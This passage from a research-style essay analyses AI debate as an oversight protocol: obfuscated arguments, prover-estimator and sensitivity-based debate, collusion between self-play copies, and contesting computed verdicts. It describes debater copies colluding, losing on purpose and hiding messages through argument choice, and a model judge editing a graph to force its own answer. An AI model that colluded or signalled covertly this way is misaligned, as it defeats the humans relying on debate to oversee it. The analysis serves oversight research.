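To see why, suppose P can answer an objection with one reply and is considering adding a second. If the second reply would block O's next move, P can wait for that move and then play the reply, having seen more of O's arguments. If it would not, P can still play it in a later turn. Playing it early might damage another of P's arguments, as B2 damaged D.

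A judge could therefore ban redundant arguments without hurting any player who is trying to win. But it should not require players to use as few arguments as possible. O might attack two of P's arguments with one general objection or with two specific ones. The general objection is shorter, but a single reply can defeat it, and Maher gives an example of a game that O wins only with the longer move.

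A rational debater could still flood the graph in a real debate, because the theorem applies to a game in which the graph contains every genuine attack and no others. A program that builds a graph from text can miss genuine attacks and include spurious ones.

The proof also assumes that there will be future turns, because P can save its second reply only if it will have a chance to use it. A debater that saves an argument when the final speech is near may never get to use it. Players can add any number of arguments in a turn, so neither can overload the other with more arguments than it can answer, which a debater can do under a word limit.

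### Two copies of one model

Developers may train a debater against itself, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Two copies of a model don't fit Maher's assumption of private arguments, because they have the same training, and the same information unless somebody gives them different documents.

This makes withholding less effective. If Pro's copy knows that the import tool skips the parser, so does Con's copy, which can raise the point. In the collusion example, P would know that the tool no longer exists and could answer D with B2, so ordinary competition would lead to the verdict that the full graph supports. Either copy may fail to think of a fact when it is relevant, but neither has a lasting advantage.

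The copies also have the same gaps in knowledge and make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly believes that all input goes through the parser, neither side will object. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that similar models can converge in debate on a view that most of them already held.

Each copy is also in a similar position to Maher's spy, since it can predict many of its opponent's replies. Finding a perfect strategy is PSPACE-complete even with full knowledge of those replies, but a debater doesn't need a perfect strategy to notice which objections its copy handles badly. This knowledge is useful when the objections are sound, but it can also help the debater win with spurious ones.

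Collusion is the more serious concern. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists cooperation between debaters against humans as a clear failure mode of debate, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that the simple debates it tests assume the two sides will oppose each other. Zero-sum rewards push each debater to win. But if both are copies of a model that prioritizes getting a particular answer accepted over its score, one copy might lose deliberately. The copies wouldn't have to exchange messages, because the same model, given the same question, may reach the same conclusion about which side should win. This danger is separate from the risk that training fails to make honesty the winning strategy.

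Maher hopes that computational difficulty will discourage collusion, since fixing a game is harder than playing it. This is weak protection against AI debaters, because much of the difficulty comes from making the loss look genuine. In the game, a loss looks genuine only if the loser has no useful argument left, and an auditor has to see the loser's private arguments to check that. Nobody has a list of the arguments a language model could have made, so Con can leave out its best objection.

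Stricter rules can't solve the problem of collusion. Maher describes a game in which O has two possible replies to P's opening, one that leads to a win and one that leads to a loss. O could innocently choose either, so a rule banning the losing reply would dictate the winner. Governatori and colleagues conclude that collusion appears to be detectable only if every permitted way of playing leads to the same winner. Naive semantics has this property for some aims, if players must move whenever they can. But under naive semantics, it mostly doesn't matter which of two conflicting arguments attacks the other.

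A debater can also use its choice of arguments to send a message unrelated to the verdict. If Pro has eight replies that would all win, its choice among them can convey three bits to the other copy or to the human reader. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this problem in a protocol where one debater reports probabilities and the other can challenge them. The verifier tolerates small errors, so a debater can distort its reports slightly without losing. Each report reveals little about the hidden subject, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which limits this tactic but doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no hidden information.

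### Which assumptions a designer can enforce

| Assumption | What a designer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters have a real basis for their arguments | Check quotations, open cited files, rerun tests | Misreadings and claims that cite nothing |
| Neither side benefits from hiding an argument | Give both sides the same documents | Facts that only one side recalls or understands |
| Nothing a debater could invent would help it | Nothing, if it can write freely | Almost every objection has a possible false reply |
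| Every recorded attack is genuine | Check each declared attack for relevance | Errors by the checker |
| Each side can answer everything | Grant extra turns for unanswered attacks | Longer debates and higher costs |
| Moves contain no redundant arguments | Test smaller versions of each move on the public graph | Errors in the graph |
| The loser used its best arguments | Ask another model to continue the losing side's case | Arguments that neither model finds |
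| Debaters don't coordinate | Run them separately and block private messages | Copies that independently reach the same plan |

The second-to-last check works best when the substitute is a model from a different developer, because a copy of the loser might withhold the same argument. If the substitute finds a reply that changes the verdict, the designer knows the debate ended too early, but not whether the loser was colluding or missed the reply.

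Adding judges would add players with their own incentives. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016) studied groups that combine their members' evaluations of one fixed graph. They found that members could often get a result they preferred by misreporting their view.

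## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater that withholds nothing and knows its opponent's argument is false can still lose because it can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update* in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a single argument whose steps all look sound and whose conclusion depends on every step. This differs from flooding, which relies on many separate weak arguments.

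### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a short critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question, so they were unlikely to work out the answer alone. In each round, the debaters broke their answers into smaller claims and objected to each other's, then took one disputed claim into the next round. The winner of the final round won the debate.

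The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous wording, but they found no rule that stopped obfuscation. To defend a wrong answer, a debater looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it implies the answer, and then defends both the claim and the implication in the same way.

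A logical example shows why the mistake becomes hard to find. Suppose F is false and A has an even chance of being true. The debater asserts "A" and "If A, then F". The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false. Splitting both statements again, with new claims that also have even chances, gives four statements. One of the four is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

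The honest debater may have good reason to believe that an error exists without being able to find it. For example, a fast test can establish that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, isn't prime without finding its factors, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one half of this argument is false. But a debater who could pick the false half each time the range of possible factors was split could factor the number.

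Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An expert may recognise the right answer from having solved many similar problems, but has to turn that intuition into steps that a layperson can check. Two of the honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters gave similar answers to the final claims, with the widest gap about 100% against 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

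The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater presents a long argument and says it probably contains no error, and the other says it probably does but can't point to one. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument, and almost all of them are correct in a dishonest one.

### What a semantics does with a hidden flaw

Suppose Pro argues that a patched program can't crash because none of the twenty functions that handle its input can fail. Pro is wrong about one of them. Con has seen many similar programs and correctly believes that some function can fail, but doesn't know which.

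Grounded semantics evaluates only recorded attacks. Con has no specific objection to any of the twenty steps, so nothing attacks them or the root claim, and the semantics accepts the false claim. Con could attack a step at random, but would have only a one-in-twenty chance of picking the faulty one.

Con could also attack the argument as a whole by saying, "One of these steps is wrong." The trouble is that Con could say this about any long argument, including a sound one:

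| Treatment of the general attack | Sound argument | Flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Accepted | Accepted |
| Allowed, and Pro has no answer | Rejected | Rejected |
| Allowed, and in mutual conflict with "No check has found an error" | Undecided | Undecided |

Every row gives both arguments the same result, and changing the semantics can't prevent this. A semantics always returns the same result for the same graph, so if a sound argument and a flawed one produce identical graphs, its result must be wrong for one of them, and the burden of proof only determines which one. A gradual semantics could separate them if the general attack were stronger against the flawed argument, but whoever sets the strengths would have to know which argument was flawed.

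Con might instead attack the conclusion with independent evidence, as the honest debater does by citing the test for primes. This works if the evidence is easy to check. If the evidence rests on another long argument, Pro can reply that one of Con's steps must be wrong, and the judge then has two conflicting arguments with no identified flaw in either.

### Twenty necessary steps

Graphs with supports can make matters worse. A program might reasonably record each of Pro's twenty steps as a supporter of the root claim and give each step a strength of 0.95. DF-QuAD treats each supporter as a reason that would help the claim even without the others, but the root claim depends on all twenty steps.

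| Steps of strength 0.95 | Root claim under DF-QuAD, starting at 0.5 | Probability that all steps hold, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Almost 1 | 0.77 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.36 |

Each additional step gives the argument another chance to fail, but under DF-QuAD it makes the claim stronger. Even if Con identifies the faulty function and reduces that step's strength to zero, the other nineteen steps keep the claim's strength at almost 1. If Con refuted nineteen of the twenty steps, the claim would still have a strength of 0.975.

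The general attack is almost as ineffective. The supporters' product in the DF-QuAD formula is so close to zero that an attack of strength v leaves g at about 1 − v and the claim at about 1 − v/2. If the steps are independent, the probability that at least one contains an error is 0.64. An attack of that strength lowers the claim only to 0.68, and an attack would need strength 1 to lower it to 0.5.

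The figure of 0.36 is also correct only if errors in different steps are unrelated, and an obfuscated argument is built so that they aren't. If exactly one of twenty steps is false and nobody knows which, each step should get a strength of 0.95, yet the probability that all twenty hold is zero. A sound argument whose steps each leave a 5% doubt has the same twenty strengths, so rating the steps one at a time doesn't show which argument is flawed.

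### Repairing the graph

One repair is to treat the steps as a set that jointly supports the claim. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (2023) describes a form of structured argumentation in which contradicting one assumption attacks every set that contains it. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends gradual semantics to frameworks of this kind, where sets can attack and support.

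With joint support, refuting one function defeats the whole group, as it should. The group's strength depends on how the semantics combines its members. Multiplying their strengths gives 0.36, but if the root claim starts at 0.5, a single supporter of that strength raises it to 0.68. To get a final strength of 0.36, a program would have to start the claim at 0, on the grounds that Pro has no other case for it.

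This correction makes it harder to prove anything with a long argument. In a twenty-step argument, the steps need an average strength of about 0.966 for their product to exceed 0.5. Formal proofs can reach near certainty at each step, but arguments about physics or software usually can't. Joint support also doesn't reveal a flaw that Con hasn't found.

The debaters could state probabilities for combinations of steps. Barnes and Christiano had a rule of this kind, under which each answer takes the previous ones as given. If exactly one of two claims is false and an honest Con doesn't know which, it can say that the first is 50% likely to be true, and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. This lets Con express what it knows without locating the error. But a dishonest Con could say the same about a sound argument, so the rules need some way to penalize false probabilities.

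A graph could also show which parts of an argument have had little checking by marking each step as tested, disputed or never examined. If the judge checks 50 of 1,024 steps at random and only one step is flawed, it has about a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Someone reading "accepted, with 974 steps unexamined" would at least know not to rely on the verdict. A sound argument of that length would get the same label, so the label is a reason to withhold judgement in both cases.

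Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is either small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Later protocols try to use robust arguments.

### Protocols that ask for less than the flaw

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formalizes the problem and suggests a test of whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. The opponent writes a related problem with a planted solution and challenges the debater to solve it. In the factoring example, the honest debater could multiply two large primes and ask which range contains a factor of the result. A debater who can't answer has no basis for its claims about which ranges contain factors of RSA-2048. The post gives cases where the test works and where it doesn't.

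Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, avoids asking anyone to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims, whose answers determine the claim's answer by an agreed rule.
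3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination using these probabilities and applies the rule. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for it.
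6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim directly, and this answer replaces the computer's draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round. The prover also gets a small opening reward if a draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

Pro's flawed argument shows why obfuscation stops paying. Consider a debate with only one split, in which the claim is true only if all twenty steps are. The estimator gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one step is false, with an equal chance for each. Every draw then makes the claim false, as the estimator predicted, so the prover gains nothing there. The prover next picks a step and says that 0.95 is too low. It gains 0.05 if the step is true and loses 0.95 if it is false:

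0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

On average the prover gains nothing, although the estimator never found the faulty function.

### Stability and what it excludes

But if the prover is honest and all twenty steps are true, the estimator can give the same false probabilities, and the prover gains only 0.05. For an honest prover to win reliably, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require its argument to be stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

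Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and 40 out of 60 do. At least ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. For an argument with twenty necessary steps, ρ is 20, because an error in any one step is enough.

The designers' choice of ρ also determines the size of the rewards. In the one-split debate, the opening reward is 1/ρ². If ρ is 4, an honest estimator loses 0.0625 and a lying one loses only 0.05, so lying is better for the estimator. If ρ is 20, the opening reward is 0.0025 and lying is no longer better. But when the estimator is honest, 0.0025 is also the prover's whole reward for honesty, and it shrinks by another factor of 20 with each further round, which makes it hard to learn from.

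Stability is needed only for the protocol to be useful, not for it to be safe. With an unstable argument, an honest prover may fail to establish a true claim, but on average a suitable estimator still prevents a dishonest one from profiting. This guarantee has some practical limits:

- It covers the average over many questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong.
- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no usable way to find it, since the method of constructing it needs the true answers at every step.
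- The bound on the estimator's work grows as 2 to the power 3q for q subclaims. Twenty subclaims at once would multiply it by about a billion billion, so the theory suits debates that split each claim into only a few parts.

An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the first version. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem. Her original question was how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can be safe without answering it, by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs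 every step, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post. Irving agreed, and told another commenter that the two debaters also need similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator could not anticipate.

This reservation seems right. Prover-estimator debate prevents a dishonest debater from gaining from obfuscation, which is valuable in training, but it hardly helps an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of necessary steps. One possible solution, mentioned in the summary, is to support a claim with many independent pieces of evidence, but someone then has to check that they are independent.

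### A simpler protocol with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with random checks. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. It loses if these answers don't imply the answer it gave for the claim. The second debater then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, measured by fractional block sensitivity, which is the same quantity as ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater draws one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human can judge it.

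In the example of the 60 studies, the second debater picks one of the 40 that supposedly support the claim. If the claim is false, at least ten of those are wrong, so the chance of picking a wrong one is at least 1/4. Over d rounds with sensitivity ρ, the chance of exposing a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1/64, and 191 repetitions would expose a false claim with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements.

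The second debater only has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are wrong. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training harder.

The protocol covers the same class of arguments as its predecessor. If 50 of 99 studies support a claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 50 and the first debater would lose under any lower limit. Pro's twenty-step argument would also fail under a limit of 4, even if every step were true. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time. Under that restriction, a chain of necessary steps requires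 about as many judgements as it has steps.

Research on checking a single AI system's work without an opponent has run into the same limit. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, construct protocols in which a verifier spot-checks a small sample of human judgements, provided that the result would hold even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. They cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because some results depend on every judgement being right. A second debater may therefore be unnecessary when an argument is robust to a few errors, and adding one doesn't remove the work of checking when it isn't.

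### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They mainly used one-billion-parameter copies of Llama 3.2, but also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned to match this judge's answers, while the prover received rewards for finding the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

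According to the paper's summary, the agents fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. But the detailed results mostly show that they failed to learn. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the untrained model's, so it is unlikely to have learned a new exploitative strategy. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

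Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from them in training, not just to scale. They also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and they don't regard the results as a refutation. They did not measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that the protocol doesn't work automatically with weak models, but a fairer test would use larger models that can write coherent subclaims.

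### What a semantics could contribute

Both protocols need an agreed rule that derives a claim's answer from the answers to its subclaims, and an argumentation semantics can provide one. The second debater could then calculate how sensitive a computed verdict is to errors in the arguments. Suppose five users independently report that the patched program ran for a month without crashing, each with a strength of 0.4, against one objection of strength 0.6. If the root claim starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD raises it to 0.66. Pro would still win with only two of the reports, so at least four of the five would have to be false to reverse the verdict. The sensitivity is 5/4, and if false reports made the verdict wrong, checking one report at random has at least an 80% chance of exposing a false one.

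A claim that survives under grounded semantics because Pro gave one reply to each of ten separate objections has a sensitivity of 10. If any reply fails, so does the claim. The sensitivity calculation shows this dependence and which replies to check, but the verdict "accepted" doesn't.

But the rule has to fit the argument. If a program records Pro's twenty necessary steps as separate supporters, DF-QuAD would reject the claim only if all twenty were false. The calculated sensitivity would be 1, the lowest possible, and the obfuscated argument would easily pass the test. A random check would then find the flaw only one time in twenty, although under the protocol a check should be certain to find it when the sensitivity is 1. The graph therefore has to distinguish steps that the claim needs from evidence that merely adds support.

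It could also record how to check each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for less precise ones. A chain of twenty mathematical steps would then cause no difficulty, because each step would be practically certain. They also note that their protocol lacks the original debate game's exchange of arguments and counterarguments, which is what an argument graph represents best.

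Pro has a reason to present necessary steps as independent evidence, so the judge can't accept Pro's grouping without checking it. But Con can challenge the grouping without finding the faulty function, by asking whether the program would still be safe if function 7 could fail. A judge can often answer that without knowing whether function 7 fails.

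## Explaining and contesting a computed verdict

A verdict is contestable if a person can challenge an element of the graph, such as an arrow or a strength, and get a recomputed verdict. Con challenges one element when it asks whether a program would still be safe if function 7 could fail. An explanation instead gives the reason one side won.

A system can explain a verdict without allowing anyone to contest it, and vice versa. A program could print its whole graph and all its calculations but accept no corrections. Another could accept the correction "Somebody did run the test suite" and announce a new winner without showing how it reached either verdict.

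### Why Pro won the patch debate

Under grounded semantics, a claim's defence explains why it is accepted. In the patch debate without the objection about the test suite (a3), grounded semantics accepts Pro's claim C because the point about the parser (a2) attacks C's only attacker, the objection about empty input (a1). The bounds check (s1) is not part of the explanation because grounded semantics ignores supports. With a3 included, Con wins because a3 attacks C and nothing attacks a3.

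For a longer debate, a program could present the defence as a conversation, along the lines of Caminada's game. The user names an attacker of the root claim, the program replies with an accepted argument that attacks it, and the user looks for an attacker of that reply. The conversation must end if each of the program's replies entered the grounded extension in an earlier round than the argument it defends.

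Under a gradual semantics, many arguments can each affect the result a little, so an explanation usually measures how much each one contributes. Jin and colleagues delete the arrow from an argument to its target, recompute the root claim's strength, and take the difference. The table applies this method to the patch debate under DF-QuAD, which gives C a final strength of 0.718. The last column shows the change that would reverse the result, which is a third kind of explanation.

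| Argument | Base strength | Contribution to C | Con wins if the base strength is |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the patch works | 0.5 | | below 0.11 |
| s1, bounds check | 0.7 | +0.350 | below 0.26 |
| a2, parser | 0.9 | +0.288 | below 0.22 |
| a3, test suite | 0.2 | −0.092 | above 0.67 |
| a1, empty input | 0.8 | −0.032 | no value is enough |

The objection about empty input has a high base strength but contributes least, because Pro answered it.

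Measuring each argument's contribution separately can mislead when arguments overlap. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporters of strength 0.95. Deleting either one lowers the claim's strength by only 0.02, so both look unimportant, but deleting both lowers it by 0.5. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) therefore measures the contribution of sets of arguments.

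### The smallest change that reverses the result

To find the reversal point for a2, write t for its strength and leave everything else alone:

final strength of a1 = 0.8 × (1 − t)

g = (1 − 0.8 × (1 − t)) × (1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.7) = 0.64t − 0.14

Pro wins as long as g is above zero, which requires t to be above about 0.22. Someone who would give a2 0.6 instead of 0.9 can see that the change wouldn't affect the verdict, because C would still end at 0.62.

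Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, define this kind of explanation for any chosen set of "mutable" arguments, the ones whose base strengths may change. The best explanation has the smallest total change. In the patch debate, the answer depends heavily on which arguments are mutable:

- If only a2 is mutable, it has to fall by 0.68.
- If everything except C is mutable, the cheapest change is to lower s1 by 0.44, and no combination does better.
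- If C is mutable too, a total change of 0.35 is enough, divided between C and s1.
- If only a1 is mutable, no explanation exists.

Kampik and colleagues look for changes that put the final strengths in a desired order, so their method also suits debates between several answers, such as Alaska and Bali. Their search often finds such changes in layered graphs, but outside some special cases they can't guarantee that an explanation exists.

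The smallest change that would reverse the verdict isn't necessarily the most likely mistake. Finding that a bulk import tool skips the parser could be enough to lower a2 by 0.68, even though that is a large change. A reviewer who checked only the smallest change would examine the bounds check and might never ask about the parser.

### What contestability guarantees

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make a semantics contestable, for graphs in which each argument has a single path to the root claim. An argument is "pro" if that path contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if it contains an odd number. The parser argument is pro because it attacks an attacker of C.

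- **Base score contestability:** raising the base strength of a pro argument never lowers the root claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the root claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. By contrast, a user who corrects a language model in a prompt can't be sure which way its answer will move.

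The paper also states that an intervention "will have a measurable effect on the output", but these properties don't guarantee this because they allow an edit to have no effect. For example, if C already had a supporter and an attacker that both ended at strength 1, adding another direct supporter or attacker of C would change nothing. The researchers report that quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties, which require a change.

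In their worked example, a system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. A user who spotted a fallacy in that argument could lower its strength to 0.5, which changed the label to true. Users might have many errors to correct, since the system was right in only about 65% of the debates in later tests by Han and colleagues. However, under these properties a mistaken edit is just as effective as a correct one.

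### Choosing the strength first

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) defines the "contestability problem" as finding weights for the arrows between arguments that give a particular argument the strength a person wants. The base strengths stay fixed. Yin and colleagues interpret an argument's base strength as how far one believes it, and the weight on an arrow as how relevant the argument is to its target.

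They first work out which strengths are possible. The argument reaches its maximum when every support in the graph has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It reaches its minimum when the attacks on it have weight 1, the supports for it have weight 0, and nothing weakens its attackers. If the semantics is continuous, it can also take any value in between. In the patch debate, someone could therefore give C any strength from 0.08 to 0.85 without adding an argument or changing a base strength.

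The algorithm estimates how much a tiny change in each weight would move the result, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats until the result is within 0.01 of the target. In tests on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with the target halfway between the minimum and the maximum, it succeeded every time, occasionally after a restart, and took less than 1.5 seconds on average. It also succeeded on denser graphs with up to about 900 arrows, where the slowest group averaged 12.5 seconds.

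The researchers had already proved that the targets were attainable, so the experiment shows that the search works, but not that the new weights would make sense to anyone. Whether they make sense matters less in one of the researchers' examples, a film recommender that rates a film 0.827 for a user who would give it 0.3, because the user is the authority on their own taste. Nobody has that authority over a factual question, such as whether a patch stops a crash, so an algorithm that takes the desired verdict as its input is a way to rig the result.

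### Corrections that carry over to other cases

Editing the graph of one debate does not correct the same mistake in later debates. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this local contestability. Its system, ArgEval, aims for global contestability, in which a correction made in one case also improves results in other cases.

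ArgEval uses a language model to read policy documents and build one general graph for each possible decision. Each argument in the graph has a condition, such as "applies to patients over 70". For each case, a model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes every argument whose condition the case doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD evaluates the rest. Changing an argument's strength in the general graph changes it for every case that meets the argument's condition.

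Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. They invented 360 patients by combining values for age, sex, tumour location and two clinical measures. An algorithm based on an oncologist's rules labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, and a score could match more than one label.

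| Model | Model scores each treatment directly | ArgEval, eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% of labels matched | 44.3% to 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

The wide ranges show the disadvantage of a shared graph, since a flaw in it affects every case.

The researchers then took a version that matched 80.1% of the labels and corrected it using a single patient. They slightly changed the strengths of the arguments about one dose of radiotherapy. They also clarified two definitions so that the model would recognise when a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, rules out surgery. The corrected version matched 87.8% of the labels across all patients, about 250 more of the 3,240 than before. This was higher than any other method using the same model, though it beat the direct scores by only about three labels.

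This is the best evidence so far that contesting an argument graph can improve its results, but the test conditions were favourable. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could correct up to 120 labels. The researchers also knew the right answers for the patient they used. Real cases vary more, and a reviewer may be wrong.

Teams that judge many similar debates could use shared graphs too. If a company has a strict testing policy, a reviewer could raise the strength of "Nobody ran the test suite" from 0.2 to 0.7 once, and the new strength would apply to every later debate about an untested patch. Because the calculation takes little compute, the company could first recalculate the verdicts of its old debates to see which ones the edit would reverse.

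### When a model contests the verdict

In ARGORA, a system by Jin and colleagues, the model judge can challenge the computed winner and overturn it if deleting one arrow in the argument graph would make the judge's own answer win.

The program starts with the judge's answer and looks for an edit that produces it, without checking whether the deleted arrow was a mistake. A reader of the edited graph would conclude that the answer won because of the remaining arguments, when it won because the judge disagreed with the original result. The overrides also hardly changed accuracy.

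ARGORA does at least report the base strengths, the graph, the final strengths and any override, so a reader can find the override and ignore it.

### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation taken from the graph is faithful to the calculation, but the 0.8 for the empty-input objection came from a language model, and the graph doesn't show why the model gave that score. The score may reflect a serious bug or the objection's confident wording. Asking the model to explain the score means relying again on its written reasoning, which the graph was supposed to replace because such reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer.

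The method of Alfano and colleagues has a similar limit. A user can object to a strength of 0.40 but has no stated reason to refute, because the number comes from word probabilities.

An explanation can also be faithful to a graph that misrepresents the debate. If the software misses the arrow from a2 to a1, it will report that Con won because nobody answered the objection about empty input. This describes the calculation accurately, but a2 did answer the objection, and only someone who reads the transcript will notice the error.

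That request is reasonable for five arguments but less so for 40. If a system scores every ordered pair, a debate with 40 arguments has 1,560 attack scores, and the transcript is probably easier to read. Dejl and colleagues stopped their graphs at two layers partly to limit users' mental effort. Freedman and colleagues suggest showing people only the most influential parts of a large graph. This would help with many debates, but a list of the most influential single arguments could omit both of the overlapping supporters in the earlier example.

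### The missing user studies

None of these systems has evidence that people understand its verdicts better or correct them well. Freedman and colleagues say they plan human evaluations, while Dejl, Jin, Yin and their colleagues leave user studies to future work. The ArgEval corrections came from the system's own designers.

Jin and colleagues examined ARGORA's reasons in one case, a fabricated report of a ransomware attack with four planted inconsistencies. Three copies of Qwen3 14B discussed the report in ARGORA, found all four inconsistencies, and concluded that it was fabricated. Two larger models working alone judged it real. The case suggests that discussion can bring out good reasons, but the researchers didn't test whether those reasons helped a reader.

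Explanations might make people's decisions worse. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who received a recommendation with an explanation either relied on the recommendation too much or dismissed it without enough thought. Yin and colleagues propose showing several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and treating the computed ranking as the system's preference, not as a decision. They also note that nobody knows whether such rankings are robust to small changes in the evidence.

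A useful experiment would plant errors, such as a missing arrow or an inflated strength, in the graphs used to compute some verdicts. Some participants would get the transcript, some the graph and some both. Researchers would count the errors participants found and the correct verdicts they wrongly changed.

### Who may contest, and what to record

The debaters have the strongest motive to contest a verdict and the least reason to be fair. They can already challenge each other's arguments during the debate, so letting the loser edit argument strengths afterwards would only prolong it. People affected by the decision, such as the patients in the medical records debate, have a better claim to be heard. A reviewer with no stake in the result could decide which of their challenges to accept.

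The form of a challenge also affects whether a debater can answer it. A reviewer who lowers a2 from 0.9 to 0.2 reverses the verdict without giving a reason. If the reviewer instead adds "A bulk import tool skips the parser" as an attack on a2, Pro can reply that the tool no longer exists. Reviewers sometimes have to challenge a number, but they could propose the new number before seeing whether it changes the winner. The same precaution applies to choosing a value ordering.

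For anyone to check these edits later, the record needs to contain more than the final graph:

- the transcript and the original graph
- the model and prompt behind each arrow and strength
- the semantics, the threshold and the burden rule
- each edit, with its author, its reason and the verdict before and after
- edits that the reviewer tried and abandoned

The last item is easy to forget. If a reviewer tries twenty small changes and keeps only the one that makes Con win, the final graph contains a single plausible-looking correction and no record of the other nineteen attempts.
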